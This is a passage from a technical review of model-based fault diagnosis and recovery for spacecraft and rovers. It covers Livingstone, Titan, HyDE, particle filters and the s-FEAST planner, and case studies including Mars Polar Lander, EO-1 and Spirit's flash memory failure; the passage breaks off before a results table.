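In the first case, Livingstone's policy is better during a braking burn, when every second of thrust matters. Titan's is better outside critical maneuvers, when losing a few seconds does no harm and the healthy engine is worth keeping. Neither policy accounts for this difference. With the two diagnoses tied, Titan's choice may even depend on the order in which the search produces them.

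One way to choose a command, from utility theory, is to multiply the value of each outcome by its probability and compare the totals. Williams and colleagues mention a version that maximizes the chance of success, but reject it because working out several states and several command sequences would take too long. That was reasonable given the processors of the time, but it means Titan issues the same command whether the most likely state has a probability of 51 or 99 per cent.

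Titan treats permanent failures more carefully. If a valve is stuck open and the goal requires it to be open, Burton uses the failure only when the valve cannot be repaired.

### Would a model have saved Mars Polar Lander?

Williams and colleagues use the loss of Mars Polar Lander in December 1999 to argue for their approach, as does Ingham. A human pilot who read an altitude of 40 metres and got a touchdown signal a split second later would suspect a faulty sensor and keep the engine running. Ingham argues that a spacecraft able to combine the two readings would have reached the same conclusion.

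The official investigation, JPL's *Report on the Loss of the Mars Polar Lander* (2000), gives a more complicated sequence:

1. The software read the touchdown sensor in each leg 100 times a second, starting long before the landing. If two readings in a row were positive, it stored a touchdown for that leg.
2. When the legs unfolded, the movement set off false signals. In tests these typically lasted between 5 and 33 milliseconds, often long enough for two readings.
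3. About a minute later, at an altitude of 40 metres, the software checked whether any sensor was reporting a touchdown at that moment, which would have shown it to be broken. The false signals had ended, so the sensors passed.
4. The software then used the stored value, which it had never cleared, and shut down the engines.

The lander was descending at about 13 metres per second and would have hit the ground at about 22 instead of the planned 2.4. Williams later said in a lecture that the shutdown happened at about 50 feet, but 40 metres is about 130 feet. The lander sent no data during the descent, so the board could not exclude six other plausible causes, though it had little doubt about this one.

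At an altitude of 40 metres, the sensors were reading correctly, and the error was in the software's memory. A program that used only the live readings would have found no touchdown and nothing to diagnose, and it would have landed safely. Conventional code would also have landed safely if it had used only those readings.

If Titan instead received the stored value, much as Livingstone received its readings through monitors, its model would need a constraint that the legs cannot be on the ground while the altimeter reads 40 metres. Without this constraint, the two readings don't conflict, and the most likely state is that the lander has landed. The rule about reversible actions would not have helped either if the model allowed the engines to restart, even though the fall from 40 metres takes only a little over two seconds.

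With the constraint, Titan would detect the contradiction and could keep the engines running. But if the model included only hardware, Titan would diagnose a fault in a healthy sensor. That mistake would be harmless at 40 metres but could matter at the surface, where the lander needed a touchdown signal to stop its engines. In one of two tests on a sister craft, two of the three legs produced false signals long enough for the software to store. The right repair is to clear the stored value, and Titan could find it only if the model represented that value as something that can be wrong.

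The altitude constraint is the best part of the argument for a model. Engineers could write it without knowing that the legs vibrate, and it would also protect against false touchdown signals from other causes. However, the lander's engineers had already written a very similar system requirement that the software must not use the touchdown data until the lander was 12 metres above the surface, a height they later changed to 40. Somebody left it out when the requirements passed to the software team, so nobody implemented or tested it. Somebody could have left the same constraint out of a plant model too.

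Other safeguards failed too. During a leg test in 1998, a wiring error kept the sensor signals from registering, and the team fixed the wiring but did not repeat the test. Before the landing, a group of over 50 senior experts listed a premature touchdown signal as a possible failure, but the contractor's description of the software satisfied them. An engineer testing the sister craft discovered the flaw after pressing the touchdown button too early, letting go, and seeing the engines shut down later.

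### Software as part of the plant

Williams and colleagues give another example of a fault that passes through software, taken from Deep Space 1's navigation routine. The probe photographs three asteroids, stores the pictures, and only then processes them to calculate its course. If the camera produces a faulty picture, the first symptom is a processing error some time later. A model of the camera alone cannot connect the two events, so the diagnosis has to follow the picture from the camera into memory and then into the processing program.

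Software doesn't fit easily into the component models that Livingstone and Titan use for hardware. A valve is in exactly one mode at a time, but a program can do several things in parallel, and each may contain smaller tasks of its own. RMPL could already represent this, because its compiler turns a control program into a hierarchical automaton, a diagram in which several locations can be active at once and a location can contain a whole automaton. In separate work in 2001, Williams, Chung and Gupta added probabilities to these automata and extended mode estimation to them. A diagnostic program can then treat the position a piece of software has reached as another hidden state and estimate it together with the modes of the hardware.

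Dropping unlikely trajectories is riskier when symptoms appear late. Nothing looks wrong when the camera produces the faulty picture, so the trajectory in which it has failed is improbable, and Titan may discard it before the processing error appears. One remedy is to search for the most likely path through the last several steps as a whole. Williams and colleagues describe this as a standard technique, but for spacecraft they prefer to track only the likely trajectories, which needs less computation, because onboard processors are so limited.

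A software fault can also be something not happening in time, and the original RMPL had no clocks. Ingham added them for both hardware and software. A lander, for example, must wait about 10 seconds after dropping its heat shield before unfolding its legs, because no sensor measures whether the shield is far enough away. With clocks, the probability of a component's next state depends on how long it has been in its present one, so the belief update must treat clock readings as part of the state.

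Ingham tried the timed version on a simulated Mars landing. The plant model included the valves, engines and parachute, as well as the navigation software's estimator, the triggers at 40 and 12 metres, and a flag for landing. A model of Mars Polar Lander would have needed these kinds of items and the constraints between them.

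## Earth Observing One and the Mars rovers: why missions did not adopt the method

In early September 2004, five years after Deep Space 1, engineers uploaded Livingstone 2, a second version of the program, to Earth Observing One (EO-1), an Earth-imaging satellite that NASA had launched in November 2000. JPL software already on board planned and carried out the satellite's observations, and Livingstone 2 checked whether the equipment responded as it should. The program ran for months with few problems. Yet two researchers who had helped to fly Livingstone later concluded that no mission had adopted it for routine use, and they tried to explain why.

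### Two imagers and a recorder

The model covered only two imagers, Hyperion and the Advanced Land Imager, and the data recorder that stored their images. Hayden, Sweet and colleagues describe the Hyperion part in *Advanced Diagnostic System on Earth Observing One*. That part had three components: an aperture cover, a sensor for the cover's position, and the electronics. The electronics could be idle, on standby, imaging, or moving between these modes. They also had two fault modes, a reported error and an unknown fault. The model predicted the kind of image to expect based on the components' modes. For example, it predicted a dark image when the electronics were on and the cover was closed.

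The team left attitude control out of the model because it involves continuous motion, which Livingstone 2, like the original Livingstone, could not model directly. A diagnostic program would have been most useful for the power system, where a fault can cause symptoms in many other systems, but the team left that out too because the project had only a year and few resources. The model also omitted the few EO-1 components that had actually failed by then.

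The engineers defined 17 scenarios: one normal imaging sequence, two normal sequences in a row, and one scenario for each of the 15 fault modes in the model. To inject a fault, they changed only the readings that a broken part would have changed. The equipment stayed healthy, as it had on Deep Space 1. Hayden, Sweet and Shulman report success in 16 of the 17 scenarios in *Lessons Learned in the Livingstone 2 on Earth Observing One Flight Experiment*.

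### Keeping several hypotheses

In most scenarios, Livingstone 2 found more than one candidate diagnosis, usually because either a component or the sensor monitoring it could have failed. The program reported all the candidates, each with a rank that stands in for the probability of the failure. The rank of a double failure is the sum of the two single ranks, much as adding the logarithms of probabilities is equivalent to multiplying the probabilities.

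Livingstone 2 also kept a record of alternative histories, so unlike the original it could revise an earlier diagnosis. If an aperture cover seems to stay closed after a command to open, either the cover or its position sensor may be stuck. If the imager then delivers a picture of the Earth, the cover must have opened, which leaves only the sensor fault. In two of the EO-1 scenarios, Livingstone 2 began with two possible diagnoses and dropped one when later readings contradicted it.

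Livingstone 2 could also separate a cause from its consequences. A cover without power does not move, so when the power supply failed, Livingstone 2 diagnosed a fault in the supply and not in the cover. EO-1's conventional monitors could not do this, and Hayden and colleagues note that a common cause such as a power failure would set off many alarms at once.

### 143 days and two false alarms

After the scenarios, the team left Livingstone 2 running for long periods totaling at least 143 days. The satellite carried out about 15 imaging sequences a day, and none of the components in the model failed. The flight therefore does not show how well Livingstone 2 would have diagnosed a real fault, but it provides some evidence about false alarms, of which there were two.

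The first came when the satellite began an imaging sequence while it was still sending stored data to Earth. Livingstone 2 received the recorder's readings but not the commands for the transmission, so it could not account for the change in the recorder and reported a fault. The second came at the end of the longest run, which lasted 55 days. The processor was fully loaded, and the software that passed commands on to Livingstone 2 fell behind. In the log, the reading that a motor had power comes 0.3 seconds before the command to switch the power on. (The paper's conclusion describes this run as free of false alarms, but its own table and log contradict that.)

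In both cases the program reasoned correctly from incomplete or badly ordered information, as it had on Deep Space 1 when a message about the ion engine disappeared. The mistakes did no harm on EO-1 because Livingstone 2 could not send commands. Choosing repairs would have required a second copy of the program, and the satellite had few spare parts to switch to. Once the program had reported a fault, it normally went on reporting it, even after a successful repair, until somebody shut the program down.

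Hayden and colleagues give a long and frank list of other shortcomings:

- Livingstone 2 could not represent a change that happens without a command, such as a relief valve opening under pressure, or an intermittent fault clearing by itself.
- It had no way to represent how serious a fault was or how soon it would become critical.
- It could not work out the satellite's initial state from the sensors. The operators had to start it while the satellite was idle, or it would raise false alarms.
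- Some instruments had their own controllers, whose internal commands Livingstone 2 did not receive. Other software had to reconstruct them.
- The model had no clock. Separate software made Livingstone 2 wait between 8 and 40 seconds for readings to arrive, because the processor was slow and busy.

Some of these problems came from adding the program to a finished satellite. Designers who plan for diagnosis from the start can make the necessary commands and readings available. But the team also had trouble extending its own model. When the planning software began to control seven new activities, the engineers wanted to model them fully. They made only a few minimal changes because they might not have been able to test the larger model properly.

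### Why no project adopted Livingstone

James Kurien of NASA Ames had helped devise Livingstone 2's method of tracking alternative histories. In *Costs and Benefits of Model-based Diagnosis* (2008), he and María Dolores R-Moreno reported that no project had adopted Livingstone in operations, despite years of work on simulators, testbeds and two spacecraft. In *Intrinsic Hurdles in Applying Automated Diagnosis and Recovery to Spacecraft* (2010), they wrote that they knew of no spacecraft project that had adopted any other model-based diagnosis program in operations either.

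They do not dispute that the technology worked. They argue that its developers judged it by what it could do, while what matters to a mission is how much the program would improve on the methods already in use. The 2010 paper proposes a way to estimate this improvement from a mission that has already flown. The analyst first works out the most that a perfect onboard system could have contributed, given the faults that occurred, then lists the events that must all happen before a real system contributes anything and reduces the estimate according to the probability of each.

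Kurien and R-Moreno applied this method to the Mars Exploration Rovers, Spirit and Opportunity, which landed in January 2004. They report that it let them identify which assumptions had made their expectations wrong.

### A rough estimate for the rovers

Figures from JPL give an independent estimate of the most that faster recovery could have gained. Matijevic and Dewell (2006), in *Anomaly Recovery and the Mars Exploration Rovers*, found that each rover had spent about 30 of some 700 Martian days (sols), or just over 4 per cent, recovering from anomalies. A program that repaired every fault instantly could therefore have given each rover at most about 30 more working days in nearly two years.

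The number is low because the team was ready to make a new plan every day, which shortened the recovery from faults. It worked this way because it expected the rovers to drive every day and meet unforeseen terrain. *Opportunity Recovers from Brief Operational Anomaly* (2006) describes a typical case. On sol 902, a fault interrupted the rover while it was taking pictures. The conventional fault protection put the rover into a safe state and restarted its software, which then no longer had a reliable position for the main antenna. On the next sol, controllers sent instructions to re-establish that position. Better onboard software might have saved a day or so.

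A real program would save only part of the 30 sols. For a rover, the chain of necessary events might look like this:

1. The fault is of a kind that the model can represent.
2. The available sensors reveal it.
3. The program finds the right diagnosis, or another one that calls for the same repair.
4. Commands alone can carry out the repair.
5. The mission allows the program to act before the ground team would have done so.

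If each of the five events has a probability of 0.8, given that the earlier ones have happened, the whole chain has a probability of 0.8⁵, or about 0.33, and the expected saving falls from 30 sols to about 10. With probabilities of 0.5, it falls to about one sol. These probabilities are only illustrative, but they show that moderate doubt about each step can remove most of the expected benefit.

False alarms reduce the saving further. At EO-1's rate of two in 143 days, a rover would have about ten in 700 sols. If each one stopped work for a day, they would cancel the whole saving in the more optimistic case. Two events are too few to establish a rate, and better timing might have prevented both. But a program that acts on its diagnoses has to recognize healthy equipment correctly every day to be useful on the few days when something breaks.

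### Repairing Spirit from Earth

Spirit's failure in January 2004 is a hard test of the idea that a distant machine needs to diagnose itself. Reeves and Neilson report in *The Mars Rover Spirit FLASH Anomaly* that the rover fell silent mid-transmission on sol 18. Engineers first blamed the weather at the Canberra ground station. Over the next two sols they narrowed down the cause, mostly by commanding the rover to send "beeps", short signals that carry no data but show whether it has received a command and can respond.

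| Sol | Evidence | Inference |
|---|---|---|
| 18 | Beeps arrived through the small antenna, but no data came through the main one | The rover could receive commands; the main antenna might be pointing the wrong way |
| 18 | The separate radio link to an orbiter also failed | Antenna pointing could not be the whole explanation, because this link needs none |
| 19 | The rover answered a command sent at the slow rate reserved for major faults | The onboard fault protection had changed the radio settings |
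| 20 | Data showed many restarts, warm electronics and a low battery | The computer was restarting repeatedly and probably staying on at night |
| 20 | The rover beeped 50 minutes after a command to shut down | The shutdown procedure was failing |
| 20 | Live data arrived but recorded data never did | The flash memory, its file system or the software that used them was suspect |

The engineers were in effect carrying out the procedure of the General Diagnostic Engine by hand.

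On sol 21 the team sent a command that made the software ignore the flash memory and set up a small, empty file system in working memory instead. The rover became controllable again, although nobody yet knew the exact cause of the problem. Over the following 11 sols the team found the cause, deleted old files, and erased and reformatted the flash memory. Scientific work resumed on sol 33.

The cause was a design error in commercial software. The file system kept entries in working memory even for deleted files, so deleting files did not free that space. One wrong setting let these entries take up all the free memory, and another made a task that asked for more memory stop running instead of receiving an error message. A health monitor detected the stopped task and restarted the computer, as its designers intended, but every restart rebuilt the same entries and the task stopped again. According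 to the Los Angeles Times' *Rover Has Spirit but Not Enough Memory*, the computer restarted more than 130 times. The stopped task also held a lock that the shutdown procedure needed, so the rover could not switch itself off and drained its batteries.

A model limited to hardware could have diagnosed this fault only as "unknown". If the model had included the flash file system as a component with an "unusable" mode, the program might have detected that restarting never helped and chosen the command that avoids the flash memory. It would not have needed information about the deleted files, which the engineers on sol 21 did not need either. But someone would have had to put the file system into the model, and the program would have had to run on the computer that kept restarting, with 15 minutes, or sometimes an hour, between restarts. It would also have had to store its conclusions somewhere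 other than the flash memory.

If all of that had worked, it would have saved Spirit about two weeks, perhaps half of the rover's total of 30 sols. But this estimate counts a near-disaster as a short delay, because the repair from Earth succeeded. NASA had planned for 90 sols, and the *Mars Exploration Rover Spirit End of Mission Report* dates the last contact with the rover to sol 2210. If there had been a 1 per cent chance of losing Spirit on sol 21, the expected loss would have been about 22 sols, nearly as much as the time the rover spent on recoveries in its first 700 sols. On the original 90-sol plan, the expected loss would have been less than one sol. An estimate from past missions therefore depends heavily on whether it includes losses that did not happen, which are much harder to measure.

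### What a mission pays

A mission has to weigh this uncertain benefit against engineering work that is fairly certain to be needed. Every spacecraft needs a new model and new monitors, and engineers have to test them against normal operations as well as faults. On EO-1, the model was limited mainly by how much of it the team had the resources to develop and test.

The new program also doesn't replace the old one, so the mission pays for both. Deep Space 1 and EO-1 both kept their conventional fault protection, and a project manager would be unlikely to remove it for an experiment. Hayden and colleagues point out that conventional monitors are also easy to write and inspect, and that operators can switch them off one at a time. For example, one of EO-1's monitors responded when the satellite began to turn towards the Sun with its instrument covers open. Operators disabled it when they needed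 this manoeuvre in the Earth's shadow, where it was safe. The effects of such a change are harder to predict with a single large model.

The method also depends on sensors, which designers limit to save weight at launch. Without the right reading, the program can only list several possible faults. That may be enough if one repair works for all of them. If not, the program has to choose a repair without knowing which fault occurred, or refer the decision to ground controllers.

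Model-based recovery is most useful on a spacecraft with some redundancy, where parts can replace each other in many combinations or where several faults have already used up the simple options. The case for it is weaker when a spacecraft has a complete spare for every important unit, because it can often recover by switching to the spares without knowing which part has failed, as Cassini's response to a loss of contact was designed to do. It is also weaker for a spacecraft with almost no spares, like EO-1, which gains little from an exact diagnosis because it has little to switch to.

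Finally, most faults can wait for people on Earth to deal with them. Neilson (2005), in *Mars exploration rovers surface fault protection*, lists what the rovers had to do on their own: keep their temperature stable, keep enough energy to survive the night, and contact Earth or an orbiter. If a machine can do these things, people have time to think about the fault, use knowledge that nobody put into a model, and test a repair on a duplicate before sending it.

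### Missions that cannot wait

The main reply to Kurien and R-Moreno is that Mars rovers are a favourable case for ground control. *Modular AI for Faults* (2025), a paper on a newer diagnosis and recovery system, argues that human help becomes impractical as missions go farther from Earth, and that some anomalies can disable a system within seconds. In *Fault Detection and Diagnosis in Spacecraft Electrical Power Systems*, Carbone and Loparo also call autonomy essential on deep-space missions that people cannot monitor and control from the ground. They consider current supervision of power systems insufficient for highly reliable operation.

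Distance from Earth is a good reason for onboard diagnosis mainly when time is short. A probe that cruises for years can usually wait a day for an answer, but a two-week recovery like Spirit's would use up most of the mission of a lander whose battery lasts 20 days. During an orbit insertion, even an hour may be too long. The rovers' 4 per cent is therefore a poor guide to such missions, and Kurien and R-Moreno's method would give a very different result for them.

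Speed is a weaker argument for the method. Livingstone 2 had to wait at least 8 seconds for its readings, so a fault that destroys equipment in one second would still need a preset response. Model-based recovery is most useful for faults that leave minutes or hours to act and for which no one has prepared a response. Such faults are rare, so the method's value depends on a few events that could each end a mission, and managers have little experience from which to estimate their probability.

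### The record since 2010

The 2010 finding still describes routine practice fairly well, though there have been more flight experiments. The software company Stottler Henke sent a small satellite to the International Space Station on 19 February 2022 and kept it there for 18 months. The company's program compared the satellite's power system with a model of normal behaviour. Stottler Henke's *Dis-MAESTRO* reports that the program detected and diagnosed faults in that system, and that a laboratory version had encountered real hardware failures. The company gives no count of faults, missed faults or false alarms, so the experiment adds little measured evidence of how well the program performs.

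Stottler Henke has also moved towards operational use. In *PWSA Satellite Fault Diagnosis*, the company says it is adapting its system, which combines a model with machine learning from past telemetry, to three military satellites. If these satellites rely on it in service, they will be a counterexample to the 2010 finding. JPL was more cautious about MONSID, the program from the Athena rover test. Its next steps for MONSID were to help check designs and to analyse mission data on the ground. It also listed "shadow mode", in which a program makes diagnoses on board but sends no commands, but marked it with a question mark.

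NASA's most ambitious plan was for Gateway, a space station near the Moon that was to run without a crew for long periods. *Integrating Planning, Diagnosis, and Execution for Vehicle Systems Management* (Aaseng, Do and colleagues, 2023) describes a prototype of its control software. Like the Remote Agent, the prototype combined a planner, an executive and a program for managing faults. One of its developers, Adam Sweet, had worked on Livingstone 2. In tests, an engine burn failed at different times and for different reasons, and the software had to replan. NASA reports that the software handled about a dozen variations in a demonstration and that the technology was due to enter the Gateway programme from fiscal year 2022.

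A later paper on Gateway's software, *Implementation of Data-Driven Fault Recovery Actions for Gateway Vehicle Systems Manager*, describes a response to an unexpected loss of contact with Earth. Engineers assembled it from simpler behaviours by giving the planner new data, because the schedule limited changes to the flight software. This makes it easier to add responses, but engineers still have to foresee the fault. It is also unclear whether the software will fly on the station. In November 2026 NASA was modifying the Power and Propulsion Element, once intended as part of Gateway, for SR-1 Freedom, a nuclear-powered spacecraft due to leave for Mars in late 2028.

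NASA still treats onboard diagnosis as a subject for early development. In August 2026 it gave PiLogic a six-month award to work on a program that assigns probabilities to diagnoses. According to the Los Angeles Times' *NASA Selects PiLogic to Advance Spacecraft Fault Detection with Exact AI* (2026), which includes information from the company, the program is meant to cover power, temperature control and attitude control, and to find failures that spread between them. The EO-1 team left out two of these systems, power and attitude control, in 2004.

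Engineers have accepted fault models more readily on the ground. Tech Briefs' *Diagnostic Models for Failure Analysis and Operations* reports that NASA built them for its Ares rocket and Orion crew capsule, and found them useful for checks before launch and for analysing which failures the sensors could detect. NASA's *Integrating Model-Based Systems Engineering and Fault Management to Enable Autonomous Space Missions* (2026) describes an even earlier use on HelioSwarm, a planned group of spacecraft that will study the solar wind. Engineers there use a model to generate failure analyses and fault trees from early design data. A fault tree is a diagram that traces a system failure back to the combinations of component failures that could cause it. At this stage a wrong result wastes some engineering time, and engineers can still add a missing sensor or spare to the design.

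## An Arctic drill and a floating test spacecraft: continuous physics and diagnostic actions

Livingstone 2, the program on EO-1, could not represent continuous motion directly. A drill model must include motion, because torque, force and speed are almost the only evidence of what is happening underground. NASA's Ames Research Center therefore developed a successor to Livingstone 2, the Hybrid Diagnostic Engine (HyDE), which combines discrete modes with continuous quantities. HyDE ran on a prototype Mars drill in the Canadian Arctic.

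### Six ways for a drill to get stuck

*Model-Based Fault Detection and Diagnosis System for NASA Mars Subsurface Drill Prototype* (Balaban, Narasimhan and colleagues, 2007) describes the drill and its software. To suit a Mars lander, the drill had to weigh less than 50 kilograms and use less than 150 watts. The air on Mars is too thin for flushing cuttings out of the hole with fluid or gas, so a rotating screw, called an auger, lifts them out. With so little power, the drill gets stuck easily, and a problem can become much worse before a command arrives from Earth.

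The model had six fault modes, and engineers wrote a recovery procedure for each:

| Fault | Evidence | Recovery |
|---|---|---|
| Binding: the auger rubs against something along its length | Auger torque rises, bit torque falls | Raise the drill while rotating fast |
| Choking: cuttings pile up near the bit | Auger torque and bit torque both rise | Raise slowly and reverse the rotation |
| Jamming: a rock stops the bit | The auger cannot turn, though its torque is normal or low | Reduce the force, then raise and reverse |
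| Inclusion: a pebble lies at the bottom | Torque spikes about once per turn | Raise, then lower slowly to shave the rock flat or pick it up |
| Hard material | Little progress despite a high force on the bit | Press harder or change to a coring bit |
| Corkscrewing: the auger screws itself into the ground | A strong pull on the drill string | Reverse out, then move up and down to shear off the obstruction |

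None of these modes necessarily means that a part has broken. The model treats the auger and the bit as components, but their modes also describe how the ground is acting on them.

### Modes with equations

In HyDE, each mode of a component comes with its own equations. A hypothesis is a possible history of the machine, with a mode for every component and a value for every variable at each time step. HyDE tests a hypothesis as follows:

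1. It checks whether any component should have changed mode without a command, for example because a quantity has passed a limit.
2. It advances the continuous variables by adding each one's rate of change multiplied by the length of the time step.
3. It predicts the sensor readings from the equations of the current modes.
4. It keeps the hypothesis if each prediction is close enough to the reading. Otherwise it uses the conflicts to search for fault transitions that would explain the readings, starting with the most probable.

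Noise can delay a symptom, so a conflict may include transitions from several earlier steps. The user sets how far back HyDE searches. For the drill, HyDE used seven of the 35 available measurements, after a filter had smoothed out normal fluctuations. Readings arrived four times a second, and an ordinary laptop could process them as they arrived.

### Weighing hypotheses by their residuals

The difference between a reading and its prediction is called the residual. HyDE's standard comparison only asks whether the residual is within a permitted range, but a program can also use its size. If a hypothesis predicts ŷ and the sensor reads y, the residual is r = y − ŷ. For normally distributed noise with standard deviation σ, the program multiplies the hypothesis's probability by

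exp(−r² / 2σ²)

and then rescales the results, as in Titan's belief update.

Suppose normal drilling predicts a torque of 10 units, choking predicts 14, and σ is 1. A reading of 13 gives residuals of 3 for normal drilling and −1 for choking, so the reading is e⁴, or about 55, times as likely under choking. If the probability of choking was 0.01 beforehand, it is now 0.36, and a second such reading raises it to 0.97, provided the errors are independent. If σ is 2, each reading is only 2.7 times as likely under choking, and it takes five readings to raise the probability of choking above one half. Setting σ too low therefore causes false alarms, and setting it too high delays the diagnosis.

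Engineers often use a Kalman filter to estimate a quantity that changes over time. The filter keeps an estimate and a measure of its uncertainty, predicts the next reading, and corrects the estimate by a fraction of the residual. *Fault-Tolerant Spacecraft Attitude Determination using State Estimation Techniques* (2025) applies two kinds of Kalman filter and a particle filter to a simulated star tracker, magnetometer and gyroscope. The method uses statistics from the filters to detect and isolate noise spikes, dropouts and biases. For recovery, it includes adding unknowns to the state the filter estimates. If a sensor's bias is one of them, the spacecraft can subtract it and keep using the sensor.

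### Four hours without supervision

The drill's first model, in 2005, estimated the hardness of the rock and calculated from it the torque the auger should need. In laboratory tests it classified the material correctly about 40 per cent of the time and detected faults correctly in about half the cases, with a false positive rate of roughly 25 per cent. Tests that summer at the Haughton impact crater on Devon Island showed that torque varied too much for reliable estimates of hardness.

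The team then rebuilt the model around the symptoms of each fault and added a sensor for torque at the bit. That sensor helps distinguish binding from choking, which both raise the auger's torque but require different recoveries. In the laboratory, the new model identified 70 to 75 per cent of faults. Back at the crater in 2006, it identified about 85 per cent, with about 5 per cent false positives. But the new model was closer to a list of symptoms, which weakens the argument that engineers who use a model don't need to foresee each fault.

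HyDE was one of three diagnostic programs on the drill. Another compared readings with fixed thresholds, and the third used a neural network to classify vibrations. An executive combined their fault probabilities. When the result indicated a fault, the executive paused the drilling plan, carried out the matching recovery procedure and resumed the plan. Together the three programs detected nearly all the faults, with a false positive rate in the low single digits. Detecting a fault is easier than identifying it, so the detection rate isn't directly comparable with HyDE's 85 per cent.

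The drill worked for 44 hours and reached a depth of 3.2 metres, through permafrost, ice and broken rock. People added drill strings and changed bits by hand but otherwise intervened little, and they once left the drill unattended for four hours. All six faults occurred during the test, some of them many times. This makes the test better evidence than the flights of Deep Space 1 and EO-1, where engineers had to simulate the faults. But Balaban and colleagues do not say how many faults their percentages are based on, and the team had already studied the drill's failures at the same crater for two summers.

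Unlike Livingstone, HyDE did not work out any repairs. Balaban and colleagues hoped to derive recoveries from the model in later work, so that engineers would not have to write one for each fault. *AI Space Cortex* (Touma, Daş and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar separation of diagnosis and recovery on a JPL testbed for a lander with a robotic arm. MONSID, the program from the Athena rover test, isolates the fault, and an executive chooses a recovery, such as a retry, a restart or a recalibration of the damaged arm.

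### Particle filters and rare faults

The current to a rover's wheel motor rises when the wheel climbs a hill and may also change when a gear breaks. A monitor that labels the current "high" or "nominal" would have to account for the terrain, and so would do most of the diagnosis itself. Dearden and Clancy (2002), in *Particle Filters for Real-Time Fault Detection in Planetary Rovers*, therefore worked directly with the continuous readings.

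One way to do this is to run a Kalman filter for each mode. But a fault that began a second ago and one that began two seconds ago have different starting conditions, so they need separate filters, and the number of filters keeps growing. A particle filter instead represents the possibilities by a fixed number of samples, called particles. Each particle is one complete guess, such as "gear broken, this current, this speed". At every step, the program does three things:

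1. It moves each particle to a new state, chosen at random according to the model's probabilities.
2. It multiplies the particle's weight by the probability of the actual reading in that state.
3. It draws a new set of particles from the old one, copying those with high weights more often.

The proportion of particles in a mode approximates that mode's probability. Computing time depends on the number of particles rather than the model's complexity, so a rover can use fewer particles when its processor is busy.

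The method's weakness is that it assigns zero probability to any mode without particles. If a fault has a 1 in 100,000 chance of occurring at each step, there is about a 90 per cent chance that none of 10,000 particles will enter the fault mode in that step. The real fault may then occur with no particle to represent it.

Dearden and Clancy met a related problem with data from Marsokhod, a six-wheeled test rover that had a broken gear in one wheel. Their model of a wheel had 23 modes, including 14 faults. With 10,000 particles and the correct fault probability of 0.01, the filter never detected the broken gear. Some particles entered the fault mode from the normal driving mode, but they kept its high current and speed. These values did not match the readings, so the particles received low weights and disappeared. When Dearden and Clancy multiplied the fault probability by ten, the filter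 detected the fault within three steps of the drive command.

Exaggerating the probability of every fault would bias the diagnosis, so Dearden and Clancy's program instead reserved at least 0.5 per cent of the particles for each mode that the wheel could reach in one step from any likely mode. It then adjusted the particles' weights to avoid bias. If a program samples a mode ten times as often as its probability warrants, for example, each of those particles should count for a tenth as much. Using the correct probability, the filter now found the broken gear seven steps after the command. The fault was real, but Dearden and Clancy show only one short piece of driving. They also expected that looking one step ahead would be inadequate for a whole rover, where most faults can happen at any time, and suggested that Livingstone could propose the modes to watch.

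### One pulse to separate two faults

More particles do not help distinguish two faults that would produce the same readings. GDE could request another measurement from a technician, but a spacecraft has to use active diagnosis, which means issuing a command that would make the two faults produce different readings.

Suppose a spacecraft at rest fires a thruster that should push it forward at 0.10 metres per second. After the pulse, the computer switches on a speed sensor, which reads zero. Either the thruster is dead and the spacecraft has not moved, or the thruster works and the sensor reads 0.10 metres per second too low. We assume these are the only possibilities and are equally likely.

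| Next action | Reading if the thruster is dead | Reading if the sensor is biased | True speed if the sensor is biased |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wait | 0 | 0 | 0.10 |
| Fire the opposite thruster | −0.10 | −0.10 | 0 |
| Fire the same thruster again | 0 | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| Fire the same thruster for half as long | 0 | 0.05 | 0.15 |

Neither waiting nor firing the opposite thruster can distinguish a dead thruster from a biased sensor, because both hypotheses predict the same change. Firing the same thruster again can. If the noise has a standard deviation of 0.02 and the sensor reads 0.09, the residuals are 0.09 for the dead thruster and −0.01 for the biased sensor. The reading favours a biased sensor by e¹⁰, or about 22,000 to 1.

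But if there is an obstacle ahead, this test doubles the speed at which the spacecraft approaches it. Firing the opposite thruster would be safer but would leave the fault undiagnosed. A half-length pulse would add less speed, and a reading of 0.05 would still favour the biased sensor by about 23 to 1.

### Searching for a safe experiment

*Online Tree-based Planning for Active Spacecraft Fault Estimation and Collision Avoidance*, a 2024 *Science Robotics* article by Ragan, Riviere and colleagues, presents a planner that makes this kind of choice, called s-FEAST (Safe Fault Estimation via Active Sensing Tree search). Ragan's 2025 doctoral thesis at the California Institute of Technology (Caltech), *Planning for an Uncertain Future*, gives the details.

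The planner starts with a list of possible faults, 40 in the main tests, and runs one Kalman filter for each. The number of filters does not grow, because s-FEAST assumes that the fault is already present and does not change during the diagnosis. The residuals determine the probability b(φ) of each fault φ, and the planner scores its knowledge by the sum

R = Σ b(φ)²

This score is 1 when one fault is certain and 1/40 when all 40 are equally likely. In the two-fault example, it starts at 0.5, and the half-length pulse would raise it to 0.92 if the reading were 0.05.

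To choose an action, s-FEAST simulates many short futures. In each, it picks a fault at random according to the current probabilities, tries a sequence of thruster commands, generates the readings that would follow, and updates the filters. At each branch it chooses the action with the highest value of

V + c √(ln N / n)

where V is the action's average score so far, N is the number of visits to the branch, n is the number of times the search has tried this action there, and c is a constant. The second term is large for actions that the search has rarely tried, so it does not settle too early on one that happened to do well. When time runs out, the spacecraft carries out the best first action, takes a real reading and plans again.

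Each predicted state must have at least a 90 per cent probability of avoiding obstacles and staying within bounds. The planner draws 100 samples of the possible state and measures how far each is from violating a limit. If these margins have mean μ and standard deviation σ, the risk is at most about σ²/μ² by Chebyshev's inequality, which holds for any distribution. The mean margin must therefore be at least √10 (about 3.2) standard deviations. This test is cautious. With a mean margin of 2 metres and a standard deviation of 1 metre, the bound is 25 per cent and the planner rejects the state, even though the risk would be only about 2 per cent if the margins were normally distributed.

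In a four-step plan, each safe step scores between 0.8 and 1, depending on what the planner has learned, and an unsafe step scores zero. Four safe steps therefore score at least 3.2, while a plan with an unsafe step scores at most 3, so learning more about the fault can't make up for a likely collision.

### The test on the flat floor

The test spacecraft floats on air bearings above a very flat floor. Caltech explains that there is almost no friction, so after a push the spacecraft keeps moving until it hits something, much as it would in space. In the main experiment, it moved towards a model comet with both of its braking thrusters not working, so it had to turn before other thrusters could slow it down. Using s-FEAST, it avoided the comet and identified the fault. It crashed when using an earlier version without the safety condition.

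Ragan also compared the planner with other methods in simulation, with 1,000 trials per scenario. One baseline fired thrusters at random and learned about the fault only incidentally. A greedy baseline chose the most informative action that looked safe one step ahead. Two standard control methods, control barrier functions and sequential convex programming, took no diagnostic actions and trusted whichever fault currently seemed most likely. This table gives the percentage of trials in which the spacecraft stayed safe throughout, starting on a collision course:

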